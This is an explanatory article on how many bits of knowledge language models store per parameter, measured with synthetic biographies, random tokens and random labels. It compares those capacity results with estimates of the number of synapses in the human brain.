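# Knowledge stored per parameter in language models compared with human memory

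## What is being compared when a model's knowledge is set against a person's?

A language model is a computer program that predicts text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on very large ones. The program stores what it learns in its parameters (also called weights), which are numbers adjusted during training. Without access to a search engine, it has to use those numbers to answer a question such as "What is the capital of Mongolia?" People answer the same question from memory, which neuroscientists locate largely in synapses, the connections between neurons that strengthen or weaken with learning. Knowledge per parameter is the amount of information a model holds divided by its number of parameters. One can attempt the same calculation for a person by dividing by the number of synapses.

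The human brain has at least 100 trillion synapses. The largest models with published sizes have between one and three trillion parameters, or one to three for every hundred synapses. Yet a good model can answer a wider range of questions about medicine, law, geography and software than any one person could, so it appears to hold more facts with far fewer connections. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has taken this as a hint that artificial networks may have a better learning procedure than the brain. Some forecasters instead use the synapse count to estimate how large an AI must be to match a person.

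### Parameters and synapses

A neural network turns its input into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by parameters, adds up the products and sends the results to the next layer. One parameter therefore sets how strongly one number in one layer affects one number in the next. Before training, the parameters have random values. In each training step, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a stretch of real text. The training program then computes a penalty, the loss, which is larger the less probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. An algorithm works out whether slightly raising or lowering each parameter would have reduced the loss, and adjusts the parameter accordingly. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained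 the model of that name on 15.5 trillion tokens in its main phase of training. After training, the values normally stay fixed while people use the model.

A synapse is the place where an output terminal of one neuron meets an input terminal of another. In a chemical synapse, the sending cell releases a messenger substance across a gap of 20 to 40 nanometres. A strong synapse affects the receiving neuron more than a weak one does. Learning changes both the strength and the number of synapses (Nowinski, 2024, *On human nanoscale synaptome*).

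Parameters and synapses are alike in that each scales the influence of one unit on another and changes with learning, and in both systems the connections vastly outnumber the units. They differ, however, in a way that matters for counting storage. A parameter's position in the network determines what it connects, so the wiring takes up no storage. In a brain the wiring differs from person to person, and Nowinski calculates that recording which two neurons a synapse joins, and at which of their terminals, takes 14 bytes (112 bits), not including the synapse's position, size or strength.

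### How many synapses a brain has

Anatomists estimate the number of synapses in a human brain by counting small samples and scaling up. The most careful count, in *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001), covers the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. The anatomists took one hemisphere at random from each brain, divided it into four major regions and estimated the volume of each. They then stained small blocks of tissue, counted the synapses under an electron microscope, and multiplied density by volume. The average for five young men was 164 trillion synapses, with a standard deviation of 17% (about 28 trillion). Human brains reach the laboratory some time after death, so the team also tested whether delay destroys synapses, using a dog, a cow and three pigs. A two-day delay lowered the density by 3.9%, which was not statistically significant.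 The method looks sound, but the sample is small.

Most other figures near this one draw on the same line of work. *Aging and the human neocortex* (Pakkenberg, Pelvig, Marner and colleagues, 2003) gives a rounded 150 trillion in a summary of such counts. According to *Number of synapses in cerebral cortex*, an entry in the BioNumbers database of biological quantities, the neurologist D. Drachman cites Pakkenberg and colleagues for the often-quoted figure of 20 billion neocortical neurons with 7,000 connections each, which makes 140 trillion connections.

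Estimates from other methods vary more widely. *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches* gives a figure of about 100 trillion for cortical spines, the small knobs on which most excitatory synapses sit. BioNumbers' *Number of synapses in cortex* lists 360 trillion synapses, based on an average of 29,800 per neuron, though the database's curator could not find that average in the paper cited as its source. The average may come from a layer-by-layer count of human cortex, described by Nowinski, that gave 29,642 synapses per neuron in tissue with only 158 neurons. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* offers some further support for a high number. It describes a computer simulation built on an assumed density of 660 million synapses per cubic millimetre, which would mean some 330 trillion synapses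 if the neocortex has a volume of roughly half a litre.

The evidence for the whole brain is worse. The familiar figure of 100 trillion synapses comes from a standard neuroscience textbook and assumes 100 billion neurons with 1,000 synapses each. It cannot be right if the neocortex alone has 150 trillion. AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence for AI forecasts, traced the equally familiar range of 100 to 500 trillion to a Wikipedia article. The article had apparently applied Drachman's 7,000 connections per neuron to the whole brain, though he had written only about the neocortex. This matters because, by the figures in *The uniqueness of the human brain*, only 16 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebral cortex. To cover every combination in the literature, Nowinski allows for 30 to 138 billion neurons with 1,000 to 30,000 synapses each. After halving the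 product, since every synapse belongs to two neurons, the range is 15 trillion to about 2,000 trillion. Its extremes combine the most unusual values of both quantities, so they are a poor guide to the likely total. The best-measured number available is about 150 trillion for the neocortex, and an error of two or three times in either direction seems possible.

### How large the models are

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose the parameter counts of their leading models, so published sizes come mostly from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The largest in late 2026 are Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Kimi's July announcement of K3 put it at 2.8 trillion parameters and called it the first open model of that size. K3.1 Pro, its successor, has the same total, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, in which the Chinese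 technology news site IT之家 reported the release of the weights on 5 November. Mistral's Large 4, released a week earlier, has 1 trillion parameters (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*), a size Kimi K2 had reached in 2025.

Some models of undisclosed size may be larger. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimated their sizes from how many obscure factual questions they answered correctly. Several were plausibly above 1.6 trillion parameters, the size of the largest open model used for calibration. However, the estimates could be about three times too high or too low, so they can't confirm that any of these models are larger.

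A model's total parameter count also doesn't show how many parameters it uses for each token. A dense model uses all of them. A mixture-of-experts model divides part of each layer into many blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K3 uses 16 of 896 experts per token. Kimi K2 has one trillion parameters in total, of which 32 billion are active, meaning used for any given token. K3.1 Pro has about 104 billion active parameters, or 3.7% of its total. That share is higher than 16 in 896 partly because some components run on every token, including two shared experts that SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* lists for K3.

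The choice of count changes the comparison a great deal. Against 150 trillion synapses, K3.1 Pro has one parameter for every 54 synapses by its total and one for every 1,400 by its active count. For stored knowledge the total is the better measure. A fact may sit in an expert that the router seldom picks, and it remains available for the occasions when the router does pick it. Li found that total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in factual scores among mixture-of-experts models, and active parameters for only 41%. Controlled experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, agree. A model with 32 experts used 8.8% of its parameters at a time, yet it could store only 1.3 times less than a dense model of the same total size. (The Li of this pair, Yuanzhi Li, is not Bojie Li, who wrote the probes.)

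### Measuring a fact in bits

Allen-Zhu and Li define a fact as a name, an attribute and a value, such as Anya Forger, birthday, 2 October 1996. The name and attribute together form a question, and the value is its answer. Comparing a birthday with an employer or a passport number requires a common unit. Information theory uses the bit, which is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. A choice among *n* equally likely options carries log₂ *n* bits, the number of times the options must be halved to leave only one.

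A birthday that could fall in any of 12 months, on any of 28 days, in any of 200 years has 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 possible values, so it carries just over 16 bits (2¹⁶ = 65,536). Allen-Zhu and Li generated artificial biographies by drawing each attribute at random from a fixed list, so they could calculate the number of bits in a whole person's biography the same way.

| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
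|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| Major subject | 100 | 6.64 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

The biographies also mention the city where each person works, which adds no bits because the employer's headquarters determines it. A model also has to learn which of 160 million possible names appear in the data, which adds about four bits per person when the data covers ten million people. Ordinary phrasing, such as a remark that someone "received mentorship and guidance", does not count as knowledge.

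The same method also measures partial knowledge. A model that knows the year of a person's birth but not the month or day has narrowed 67,200 possible dates to 336, so it holds 7.6 of the 16 bits. A model that gives the correct date a probability of one half is one bit short of full knowledge. Researchers can read these probabilities directly from the model's output. A quiz score is cruder because it counts only right answers.

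Real facts are harder to measure in bits than artificial ones, because their values are not equally likely. A value that a well-informed guesser would name with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, so a surprising answer carries more than an obvious one. Li gives the example of a founding year, which a computer might store in 32 bits. Most institutions that people ask about date from roughly 1500 onwards, which leaves some 500 candidates and about 9 bits. Any total for the facts in a real model or person depends on similar assumptions about what could have been guessed.

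### Written size, capacity and knowledge

People use "bits per parameter", or a similar term, for three different quantities, and much confusion comes from substituting one for another.

The written size is the number of bits a computer uses to record each parameter, commonly 16. Quantization means rounding the parameters so that each takes fewer bits, usually 8 or 4. According to IT之家, K3.1 Pro's file takes about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter and about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits.

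A model's knowledge capacity is the most information about its training data that it can hold. This cannot exceed the model's written size. A model with *P* parameters of 8 bits each has at most 2 to the power 8*P* different states, so it cannot distinguish between more possible collections of facts than that, and its capacity is at most 8 bits per parameter. Real capacity is well below this limit, at about 2 bits per parameter in the experiments of Allen-Zhu and Li. At that rate, K3.1 Pro could hold at most 5.6 trillion bits, an eighth of the 44.8 trillion bits (5.6 terabytes) in its 16-bit file. Capacity also does not shrink in proportion to written size. When Allen-Zhu and Li rounded the parameters of trained models from 16 bits to 8, capacity hardly changed, but rounding to 4 bits lowered it to about 0.7 bits per parameter.

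The knowledge a model actually holds is smaller still. Many facts appear only a few times in web training text, too few for the model to store them reliably. Parameters are also used for more than facts. Li divides them into shares for specific facts, for skills such as reasoning and following instructions, and for language itself.

Nowinski estimates that a map of which neurons connect to which in a human brain would take up about 6 petabytes, assuming 86 billion neurons with 10,000 synapses each. This is the disk space needed to store the map, and it can't be used to work out how many facts a person remembers.

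## How was the figure of two bits per parameter measured?

Allen-Zhu and Li trained language models only on biographies they had invented, whose content in bits they knew. They then worked out how many of those bits each trained model had kept and divided that by the model's number of parameters. The work is Part 3.3 of their series *Physics of Language Models*.

Scores on tests of real-world knowledge would not have given this figure, because nobody knows how many stored facts each right answer represents. Meta's LLaMA model with 70 billion parameters scores 63.6% on one such benchmark, and the version with 7 billion scores 48.9%. The larger model has ten times the parameters and scores 1.3 times as high, but that doesn't mean it holds only 1.3 times as much knowledge. Comparisons between different companies' models are even less reliable, because the models also learned from different text.

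### Invented people

In the main experiment, each data set describes between 10,000 and 10 million fictional people. A program draws each person's name and attributes at random and writes a short biography with one sentence for each of six attributes, including the city where the person works. One example is Anya Briar Forger, who "spent her early years in Princeton, NJ" and studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

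The program has 50 sentence templates for each attribute and shuffles the order of the six sentences, so it can write any one person's biography in about 11 trillion ways. In the main experiment every fact appeared 1,000 times (1,000 "exposures"), but a model would almost never see the same paragraph twice. This was meant to imitate a well-known fact, such as the capital of the United States, that many web pages state in different words.

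The models used the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with a newer method of tracking word order. Allen-Zhu and Li trained each one from random starting values. They varied the number of people, and they varied the number and width of the layers to get models from 1 million to 0.5 billion parameters. The run that used the most computing in this setting, on 10 million people, took eight and a half days on 64 Nvidia A100 processors.

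The final figure is higher because the parameter count leaves out part of the model. GPT-2 has a block of parameters for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, but the biographies use only 3,275 of those tokens, so the count excludes the unused blocks. The small version of GPT-2 is usually said to have 124 million parameters, but it has 88 million by this count. Leaving out the unused blocks is reasonable, since they could not have learned anything, but anyone who repeats the experiment with the usual count will get a lower ratio.

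### Why only some of the words count

A model's loss on a token, in bits, is log₂(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Most of the words in the sentence about Anya Forger's university belong to the template, and a model that has learned the templates predicts those words well whether or not it knows where she studied. Averaging the loss over every word would therefore mostly measure how well the model knows the templates, so Allen-Zhu and Li use only the loss on the name and the attribute values.

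They also sum the loss over the tokens of a value instead of averaging it. Suppose a model gives "October" a probability of 0.8, then "2" a probability of 0.5, and then "1996" a probability of 1. The probability of the whole date is the product, 0.4, and the loss is 1.3 bits. A birth date contains 16 bits, so the model stores 14.7 bits. The sum does not depend on how the text is split into tokens. GPT-2 treats a year such as 1991 as one token while LLaMA splits it into four digits, so the average loss would differ between them even if both stored the date equally well.

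### From loss to stored bits

Stored bits can be calculated from loss because information about the invented people can reach the finished model only through its parameters. In the simplest case, the model has one fact to learn, a university drawn at random from a list of 300. Suppose the parameters can take *M* different combined settings and, after training, the model assigns probability *p* to the right university.

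Now imagine someone who has never seen the training data. This person picks one of the *M* settings at random, loads it into the network and reads off an answer. With probability at least 1/*M*, the pick is the setting that training produced, and then the answer is right with probability *p*. So this blind guess succeeds with probability at least *p*/*M*. But nobody can blindly guess a random university more than one time in 300. It follows that *p*/*M* is at most 1/300, which rearranges to

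log₂ *M* ≥ log₂ 300 − log₂(1/*p*)

The left side is the number of bits the parameters can hold. The right side is the number of bits in the fact minus the model's loss on it. A model must hold at least 8.2 bits to always give the right university, but needs none to spread its guesses evenly over the list.

With many independent facts the bits add up. Allen-Zhu and Li prove a general version for whole data sets, which for the biographies comes to

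log₂ *M* ≥ *N* × (log₂ *N*₀ − name loss) + *N* × (log₂ *S*₀ − value loss)

where *N* is the number of people in the data, *N*₀ is the 160 million possible names, and *S*₀ is the number of possible combinations of attributes, about 212 trillion. Both losses are in bits and averaged over people. (The exact theorem has *N*₀ − *N* in place of *N*₀, because no two people share a name. With 10 million people this changes the result by less than 0.1 bits per person.) The capacity ratio is the right-hand side divided by the number of parameters, *P*:

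*R* = *N* × (log₂ *N*₀ − name loss + log₂ *S*₀ − value loss) / *P*

The result is a minimum because the formula does not count the sentence templates or the lists of possible cities and universities, which a model also has to store. For a model with perfect recall, however, this minimum nearly equals the length of the shortest possible description of the data.

The blind-guess argument also shows why the facts have to be random. If the biographies were fixed in advance, a programmer could build them into the network's design, and the model would reproduce them without any adjustable parameters. The bound therefore applies to an average over randomly drawn data sets. Random facts also make memory easier to measure. In real biographies a birth city is a clue to the university, so a model that had learned only the general pattern would appear to remember individual facts. The invented attributes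 that the formula counts avoid this problem because they are independent of one another.

### How many parameters ten million people need

The attributes of one person contain log₂ *S*₀ = 47.6 bits. Even a perfect model has some loss on names, because nothing indicates whose biography comes next. The best it can do is give each of the *N* people in the data a probability of 1/*N*, which gives a loss of log₂ *N*. The name then contributes log₂(*N*₀/*N*) bits, the information in knowing which of the *N*₀ possible names occur in the data. With 10 million people and 160 million possible names, that is log₂ 16, or 4 bits.

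Each person therefore contributes 51.6 bits, and 10 million people contribute 516 million. At two bits per parameter, a model needs about 258 million parameters to store them. Smaller data sets have more bits per person because a smaller selection of names is harder to guess.

| People in the data | Bits per name | Bits per person | Total bits (millions) | Parameters needed at 2 bits each (millions) |
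|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10.6 | 58.2 | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| 1 million | 7.3 | 54.9 | 55 | 27 |
| 10 million | 4.0 | 51.6 | 516 | 258 |

Dividing the total bits by a model's parameters gives the ratio the model would reach with perfect recall. A model of 258 million parameters trained on 10 million people can reach at most 2 bits per parameter. To find a model's limit, the experimenters therefore have to train it on more than it can learn.

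### Two bits per parameter

After 1,000 exposures, the peak ratio was between 2 and 2.3 bits per parameter, whatever the depth or width of the models. A single peak could have been a fluke, so Allen-Zhu and Li also report that models learned nearly all of the data whenever it needed 1.8 bits per parameter or less. For data on 10 million people, this means about 287 million parameters are enough for near-perfect recall.

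The upper limit of 2.3 has less support for large models than for small ones. To save computing time, the experiment used only one size of model for each data set of 2 million people or more, chosen so that perfect recall would give a ratio of about 2. For 10 million people, the model had 20 layers and, by the paper's count, roughly 255 million parameters. Such a run can show that a model stores two bits per parameter, but not whether it could store three. On data sets of 1 million people or fewer, only models below about 24 million parameters had enough data to be able to exceed 2.3. The ratio stayed in the same narrow range from 1 million parameters up to that size, so a similar limit for larger models is a sensible guess. Applying it to Kimi K3.1 Pro is still a large extrapolation, because that model has about 5,600 times as many parameters as the largest one in the experiment.

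Treating two bits per parameter as a limit also assumes that the models had finished learning. At 100 exposures they stored only about 1 bit per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude from the results at 1,000 exposures that further training may not help, but they don't report any longer runs. The figure of two is what ordinary training achieved, and the bound does not predict it.

The authors then tested whether the number depended on the data. In one variant, each person had a single fixed biography, which the model read 1,000 times. In another, Meta's LLaMA 2 model wrote 40 different biographies of each person, producing 22 gigabytes of text for a million people. The peak was slightly lower in both cases but still about 2 bits per parameter, so 40 versions of the same facts did not require a model 40 times larger. The authors suggest that the peak fell because the fixed biographies led models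 to use capacity on sentence structure, and because LLaMA 2 had added irrelevant details, usually different ones each time.

Allen-Zhu and Li also used a more abstract data set, in which each person had numbered IDs made of random symbols instead of a biography. They varied the number of attributes from 1 to 50, the number of possible values for each part of an ID from 10 to 10,000, and the size of the symbol vocabulary from 20 to 40,000. The possible values are also random strings, and the formula has an extra term for learning them. The peak ratio was at least 2 in every setting. This is the best evidence that the result depends little on the kind of fact, such as a birthday or university, although all of these facts have the same simple form of a name, an attribute and a value.

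### Other network designs

GPT-2 is a Transformer, a type of neural network whose layers have two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each token separately. Many researchers believe that models store facts mainly in the MLPs. If that were so, a model without MLPs should store far less per parameter.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained GPT-2 models with MLPs a quarter of the normal size and others with none. With 1,000 exposures, both kinds came close to the usual two bits per remaining parameter, so attention layers can store facts too. LLaMA and Mistral, two later and widely used designs, also came close to GPT-2. LLaMA models below 10 million parameters fell slightly short, but this gap disappeared when the models used the same parameters to read tokens in and to predict them. Models with a single layer also did slightly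 worse.

Model design mattered more when each fact appeared only 100 times. In that case, removing the MLPs cut the ratio by more than a factor of 1.5. With so little training, the ratio partly reflects how quickly a design learns. The agreement among designs at 1,000 exposures makes a common limit plausible.

### Reciting and answering

A model may be able to complete the sentence "Anya Briar Forger was born on" and still fail to answer a question about her birthday. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore trained their already trained models further on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birthday of Anya Briar Forger?", and then tested them on questions about the other half. The extra training could teach a model how to answer questions, but it didn't include the facts about the people in the test.

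The models answered from memory almost as well as they recited. Only models right at the limit of their capacity did noticeably worse, with total accuracy lower by a factor of 1.2. Two choices favour the models, which is fair for a test of whether the knowledge can be extracted at all. The extra training used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small set of additional ones, and the authors report the best of nine settings for each model. They also counted correct answers without converting them to bits, so the two-bit figure comes from the recitation test.

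In an earlier part of the series, Allen-Zhu and Li studied the same kind of biography and found a strong correlation between how varied the training text was and how well models could answer questions about it. Models that had seen only one fixed biography per person could recite it but answer almost no questions about it, yet by the capacity formula they also held about two bits per parameter. The ratio therefore measures what a model can reproduce in a familiar sentence. Whether the model can use those facts in other ways depends on how the training text presented them.

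### Where in the model the facts sit

Allen-Zhu and Li removed the last layer of their models and checked how much knowledge they could still read out of the remaining layers. In models near their capacity limit, the loss could be much larger than one layer's proportional share, which would be about 5% of the facts in a 20-layer model. They compare the layers to a safe with several combination locks, where one missing number can keep the whole safe shut.

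This is weak evidence, because the authors thought the experiment too uninteresting to include and describe it in only a few sentences, without numbers. Another possible explanation is that the last layer does much of the work of turning stored information into an answer, and the facts are still in the earlier layers but in a form that is hard to read. The results for models without MLPs are firmer evidence that facts can be stored in more than one kind of component.

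### Later versions and follow-up work

The two-bit figure has not changed since the paper's first version in April 2024. The ICLR machine-learning conference reviewed Allen-Zhu and Li's full paper and published a ten-page extended abstract of it in 2025, with the same definitions, bound and ratio.

Allen-Zhu has since reused the biographies, without Li, to compare network designs. They are one of five artificial tasks in his Part 4.1 (2025), where each fact appears only 100 times. He found that adding Canon layers, small components that mix each token's internal numbers with those of the three tokens before it, raised knowledge capacity by 10 to 15%. Linear models, which replace full attention over earlier text with a compressed running summary, stored about 40% more knowledge than Transformers when both had Canon layers. These gains are consistent with the limit of about two bits per parameter,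 because Allen-Zhu describes them as differences in how fast the models learn. He chose 100 exposures because 1,000 would have made the designs look more alike.

Part 4.2 moved from artificial text to web text. Allen-Zhu trained 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on one to two trillion tokens each, at about $100,000 per run for the largest size. Most of the predictions from the artificial tasks about which designs work better held up, which is encouraging for the method. But the study compared the models on standard benchmarks and on finding information in a passage, so it does not test whether a model trained on web text can hold two bits per parameter.

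### Could a small model hold Wikipedia?

At two bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li predict that this is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. The prediction was in the abstract of the 2024 paper. The conference version moved it to a remark in the main text, and their conference slides repeat it.

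The figure of 14 billion bits is the measured ratio multiplied by the size of the model. The amount of knowledge in the texts, however, is an estimate based on word counts. English Wikipedia had 4.5 billion words in February 2024. For textbooks, Allen-Zhu and Li searched the catalogues of three large publishers and found fewer than 2,100 titles at Pearson, fewer than 69,000 at Wiley and fewer than 24,000 at McGraw Hill. Many of McGraw Hill's school titles were versions of the same book for different American states, and the program that counted Wiley's titles may have counted some twice. Allen-Zhu and Li settled on at most 100,000 books of 160,000 words each, or 16 billion words. Together with Wikipedia that makes 20.5 billion words, which they "believe" contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. They give no calculation for this last step.

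The claim is true only if the texts contain less than 0.68 bits of knowledge per word on average. The invented biographies provide a rough check. Anya Forger's biography has 54 words and, in a data set of 10 million people, contains 51.6 bits of knowledge, or about 0.96 bits per word. If Wikipedia and the textbooks were equally dense, they would contain nearly 20 billion bits, and a model would need about 10 billion parameters to hold them.

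Real text could be more or less dense than the text in the experiment. Textbooks explain things at length and repeat one another, and a well-informed reader could guess many of their facts, but an encyclopedia is full of dates, figures and unusual names. The names in the experiment contributed only four bits each because one in every 16 possible names was in the data, whereas real names are usually much harder to guess.

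The claim looks safe for Wikipedia alone. Its 4.5 billion words would exceed 14 billion bits only if they averaged more than 3.1 bits each, which is three times the density of the biographies. With the textbooks included, the claim could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Either way, it applies to a model that has seen every fact about 1,000 times in varied wording and uses its parameters for little else, unlike a model trained on the web.

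## Why do other experiments give figures from under one bit to about five?

Other researchers measured bits per parameter using random tokens or random labels instead of biographies, and their results range from about 0.8 to about 5. All calculate stored bits much as Allen-Zhu and Li do, by comparing the information in the data with what the model still fails to predict. Their experiments differ in the data they use and in how they train the model to store it.

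### Random tokens: about 3.5 bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small GPT-2-style models on sequences of 64 tokens, each picked at random from a list of 2,048. A choice among 2,048 options carries 11 bits, so each sequence carries 704. Since no token or sequence helps to predict another, a model that has stored nothing has an average loss of at least 704 bits per sequence. A model whose loss on a training sequence is 200 bits has stored the other 504. Morris and colleagues describe this as compression, because a program with access to the model could encode the sequence in 200 bits instead of 704.

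In one experiment, researchers trained each model on data sets of increasing size. The models stored small data sets completely, but beyond a certain size the total number of bits stored stopped rising. A model with 6.9 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, the content of some 36,000 sequences. A model's capacity is the highest total it reached on any data set. In sixteen models with between 80,000 and 6.9 million parameters, capacity averaged 3.51 bits per parameter at 16-bit precision, and single models ranged from 2.9 to 3.9. The commonly quoted figure of 3.6 comes from a line fitted through such results.

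The team then tested whether a model stores either the whole data set or 3.64 bits per parameter, whichever is less, regardless of sequence length or vocabulary size. They used a two-layer model and 4,096 sequences, first varying the length of the sequences from 4 to 256 tokens and then the size of the vocabulary from 128 to 4,096. Predictions based on the ratio were off by less than 2% on average. This is good evidence that the ratio is a property of the model and its training, at least for random data and models of under a million parameters.

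### Real text, and what happens when a model is full

With real text, a low loss on a passage does not prove that the model has stored anything about it. A model can answer "What is 2 to the power 100?" because it has seen the answer or because it can multiply. Morris and colleagues separate memorization from generalization using a reference model trained on a much larger collection of the same kind of text. If the reference model has a loss of 100 bits on a passage and the tested model has a loss of 60, the passage counts as 40 memorized bits. A passage that the reference model predicts at least as well as the tested model does counts as zero.

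For this experiment, Morris and colleagues used web text in 64-token pieces and removed all duplicates. As they added text, the number of memorized bits first rose and then fell. The models' loss on unseen text rose as the data set approached the model's capacity and fell once the data set exceeded it, a pattern called double descent. They suggest that a model with no room to store each passage separately has to rely on patterns that many passages share.

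A recitation test fits this account. Researchers gave a model the first 32 tokens of a passage and checked whether it produced the rest. Models trained on very little text could do this for every passage. Models trained on the largest data sets completed passages from their training text about as often as passages they had never seen, so memorization no longer explained the successes. The passages a full model still memorized were mostly unusual. In a mainly English data set, 17 of the 20 most memorized passages contained text in languages such as Japanese, Chinese and Hebrew.

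The split between memorization and generalization doesn't measure factual knowledge. The wider text states many times that Paris is the capital of France, so the reference model learns it too, and the fact counts as generalization. Allen-Zhu and Li would count it as stored knowledge. The drop in memorized bits in a full model therefore doesn't mean that the model stores fewer facts. Only the capacity figure from random tokens is relevant to the comparison with people.

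### Recurrent networks: three to six bits

The highest figures, which are also the oldest, come from *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo, 2016). Many language programs used recurrent networks before the Transformer. A recurrent network works through its input in steps and applies the same parameters at every step. The researchers gave each network random strings of zeros and ones and trained it to learn a randomly assigned yes-or-no label for each string.

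A correct answer is weak evidence here, since a coin toss is right half the time. The researchers therefore calculated the information in the answers. If a network gets a fraction *p* of the labels right, each label contributes

1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits. That is one bit per label at 100% correct, about half a bit at 90%, and nothing at 50%.

An automatic search looked for the number of labels and the training settings that together stored the most information. It ran the training from start to finish more than a thousand times for each size of network. Across six designs, the best runs stored between 3 and 6 bits per parameter, averaging about 5, which is close to an estimate of 4.7 bits per synapse that neuroscientists had just published. Networks that could use only ReLU, a common and simple way of transforming a unit's output, reached about 3.5 bits.

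Two features of the experiment raise the figure. Collins and colleagues report the best result of a very long search, while most other researchers try a handful of settings. They also found that the networks stored more per parameter when they processed the input for more steps, up to a point, so reusing the same parameters seems to help. The experiment shows that trained networks can store well over two bits per parameter, but it gives little evidence about how much a Transformer stores in ordinary training.

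### Random labels: about 0.8 bits

The lowest figure, 0.785 bits for each additional parameter, comes from a study of grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later learns the rule behind them. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) measured the capacity of their own small Transformers to find out whether grokking depends on how much a model can memorize. Each example had four random tokens followed by one random label, with 115 possible values for each. Only the label counts toward the information stored, and it contains 6.8 bits.

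These models had only 5,550 to about 20,700 parameters, but size is probably not the reason for the low figure. The smallest models of Morris and colleagues had 80,000 parameters and stored more per parameter than the average for all their models. The training settings are a better explanation. Song and Ye used the settings of their grokking experiments, which discourage memorization. They set weight decay, which pulls every parameter towards zero at each step, to 1.0, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li used 0.02 or less for the main biography runs. They also used dropout, which randomly switches off some of the signals in the network during training. Song and Ye also disclose that a programming error disabled the component that tells the network where each token stands in the sequence.

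Training also ended after at most 5,000 passes through the data, or sooner if the loss stopped improving. That matters because a network takes far longer to memorize data that nearly fill it. In separate timing runs, Song and Ye measured how many passes a model needed to get 99% of random labels right. Their fitted curve gives about 37 passes for data worth a tenth of the measured capacity and about 3,100 for data worth half of it. They say 0.785 is the amount their models achieved, not an upper limit for the design, and it is best read as a unit for their own experiments.

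### Adapters: two to 3.4 bits

LoRA and similar methods add a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter, to a trained model without changing the rest of it. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained adapters on the same kind of 704-bit random sequences that Morris and colleagues used. They were concerned about privacy because people share adapters trained on confidential data.

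Most of their evidence comes from a model with 2.2 million parameters, which was small enough for long training runs. When they trained all of its parameters, it stored 3.95 bits per parameter. That agrees with the 3.83 that Morris and colleagues found at the same 32-bit precision, so two teams have now obtained nearly the same result independently. Adapters stored less, between 2.0 and 3.4 bits for each parameter they added:

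| Trained part | Trained parameters | Bits per trained parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| Large adapter on all layers | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| Adapter on MLPs only | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| Adapter on attention only | 37,000 | 2.03 |
| Smallest adapter on all layers | 12,000 | 2.39 |

Tan and colleagues also tried adapters on Qwen2.5, a family of language models from Alibaba. The smallest type of adapter stored 2.5 bits per parameter on the version with 0.5 billion parameters and 2.0 on the version with 1.5 billion. Both numbers were still rising when training stopped.

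Some of their short runs gave readings of zero, but the adapters could still have learned something. A model trained on real text initially predicts random tokens worse than uniform guessing would. The smaller Qwen2.5 model had an initial loss of 1,068 bits on a 704-bit sequence, so an adapter has to reduce the loss by 364 bits before any storage registers.

In another experiment, they attached an adapter to a model with random, untrained parameters, and the adapter stored 0.71 bits per parameter. The fixed part of the model could not produce confident predictions, however much information the adapter stored. When they added a single trainable number that scaled up all the outputs, the figure rose to 3.23. Anyone who saw only the first figure would have concluded that an adapter needs a well-trained model beneath it to store information.

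### An old limit of two bits per weight

The simplest neural network, the single-layer perceptron, multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the products, and answers "yes" if the total is above zero. Thomas Cover (1965) and Elizabeth Gardner (1988) worked out that it can learn two random yes-or-no labels per weight. Each label carries one bit, so that is two bits per weight.

A perceptron with two weights can be drawn on a sheet of paper. Each input is a point, and the weights fix a straight line through the centre of the sheet. Points on one side of the line are labelled "yes" and the rest "no". Turning the line through a full circle produces every possible labelling. The line passes over each point twice, and the labelling changes each time, so there are twice as many possible labellings as points, provided that no two points lie on the same line through the centre.

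| Points | Conceivable labellings | Labellings the perceptron can produce |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 |
| 5 | 32 | 10 |

With four points, or two per weight, the perceptron can produce exactly half of the labellings. Perceptrons with any number of weights can also produce exactly half at two points per weight. In larger perceptrons, the fraction drops quickly from nearly all to nearly none around this point. With 100 weights, a perceptron can produce more than 99.9% of the labellings of 150 points, half of those of 200 points and fewer than 0.1% of those of 250. For very large perceptrons, two labels per weight is effectively a sharp limit. Collins and colleagues describe the capacity as "at least" two bits per parameter, while Morris and colleagues describe it as "up to" two. For perfect recall of random labels, "up to" is the accurate wording.

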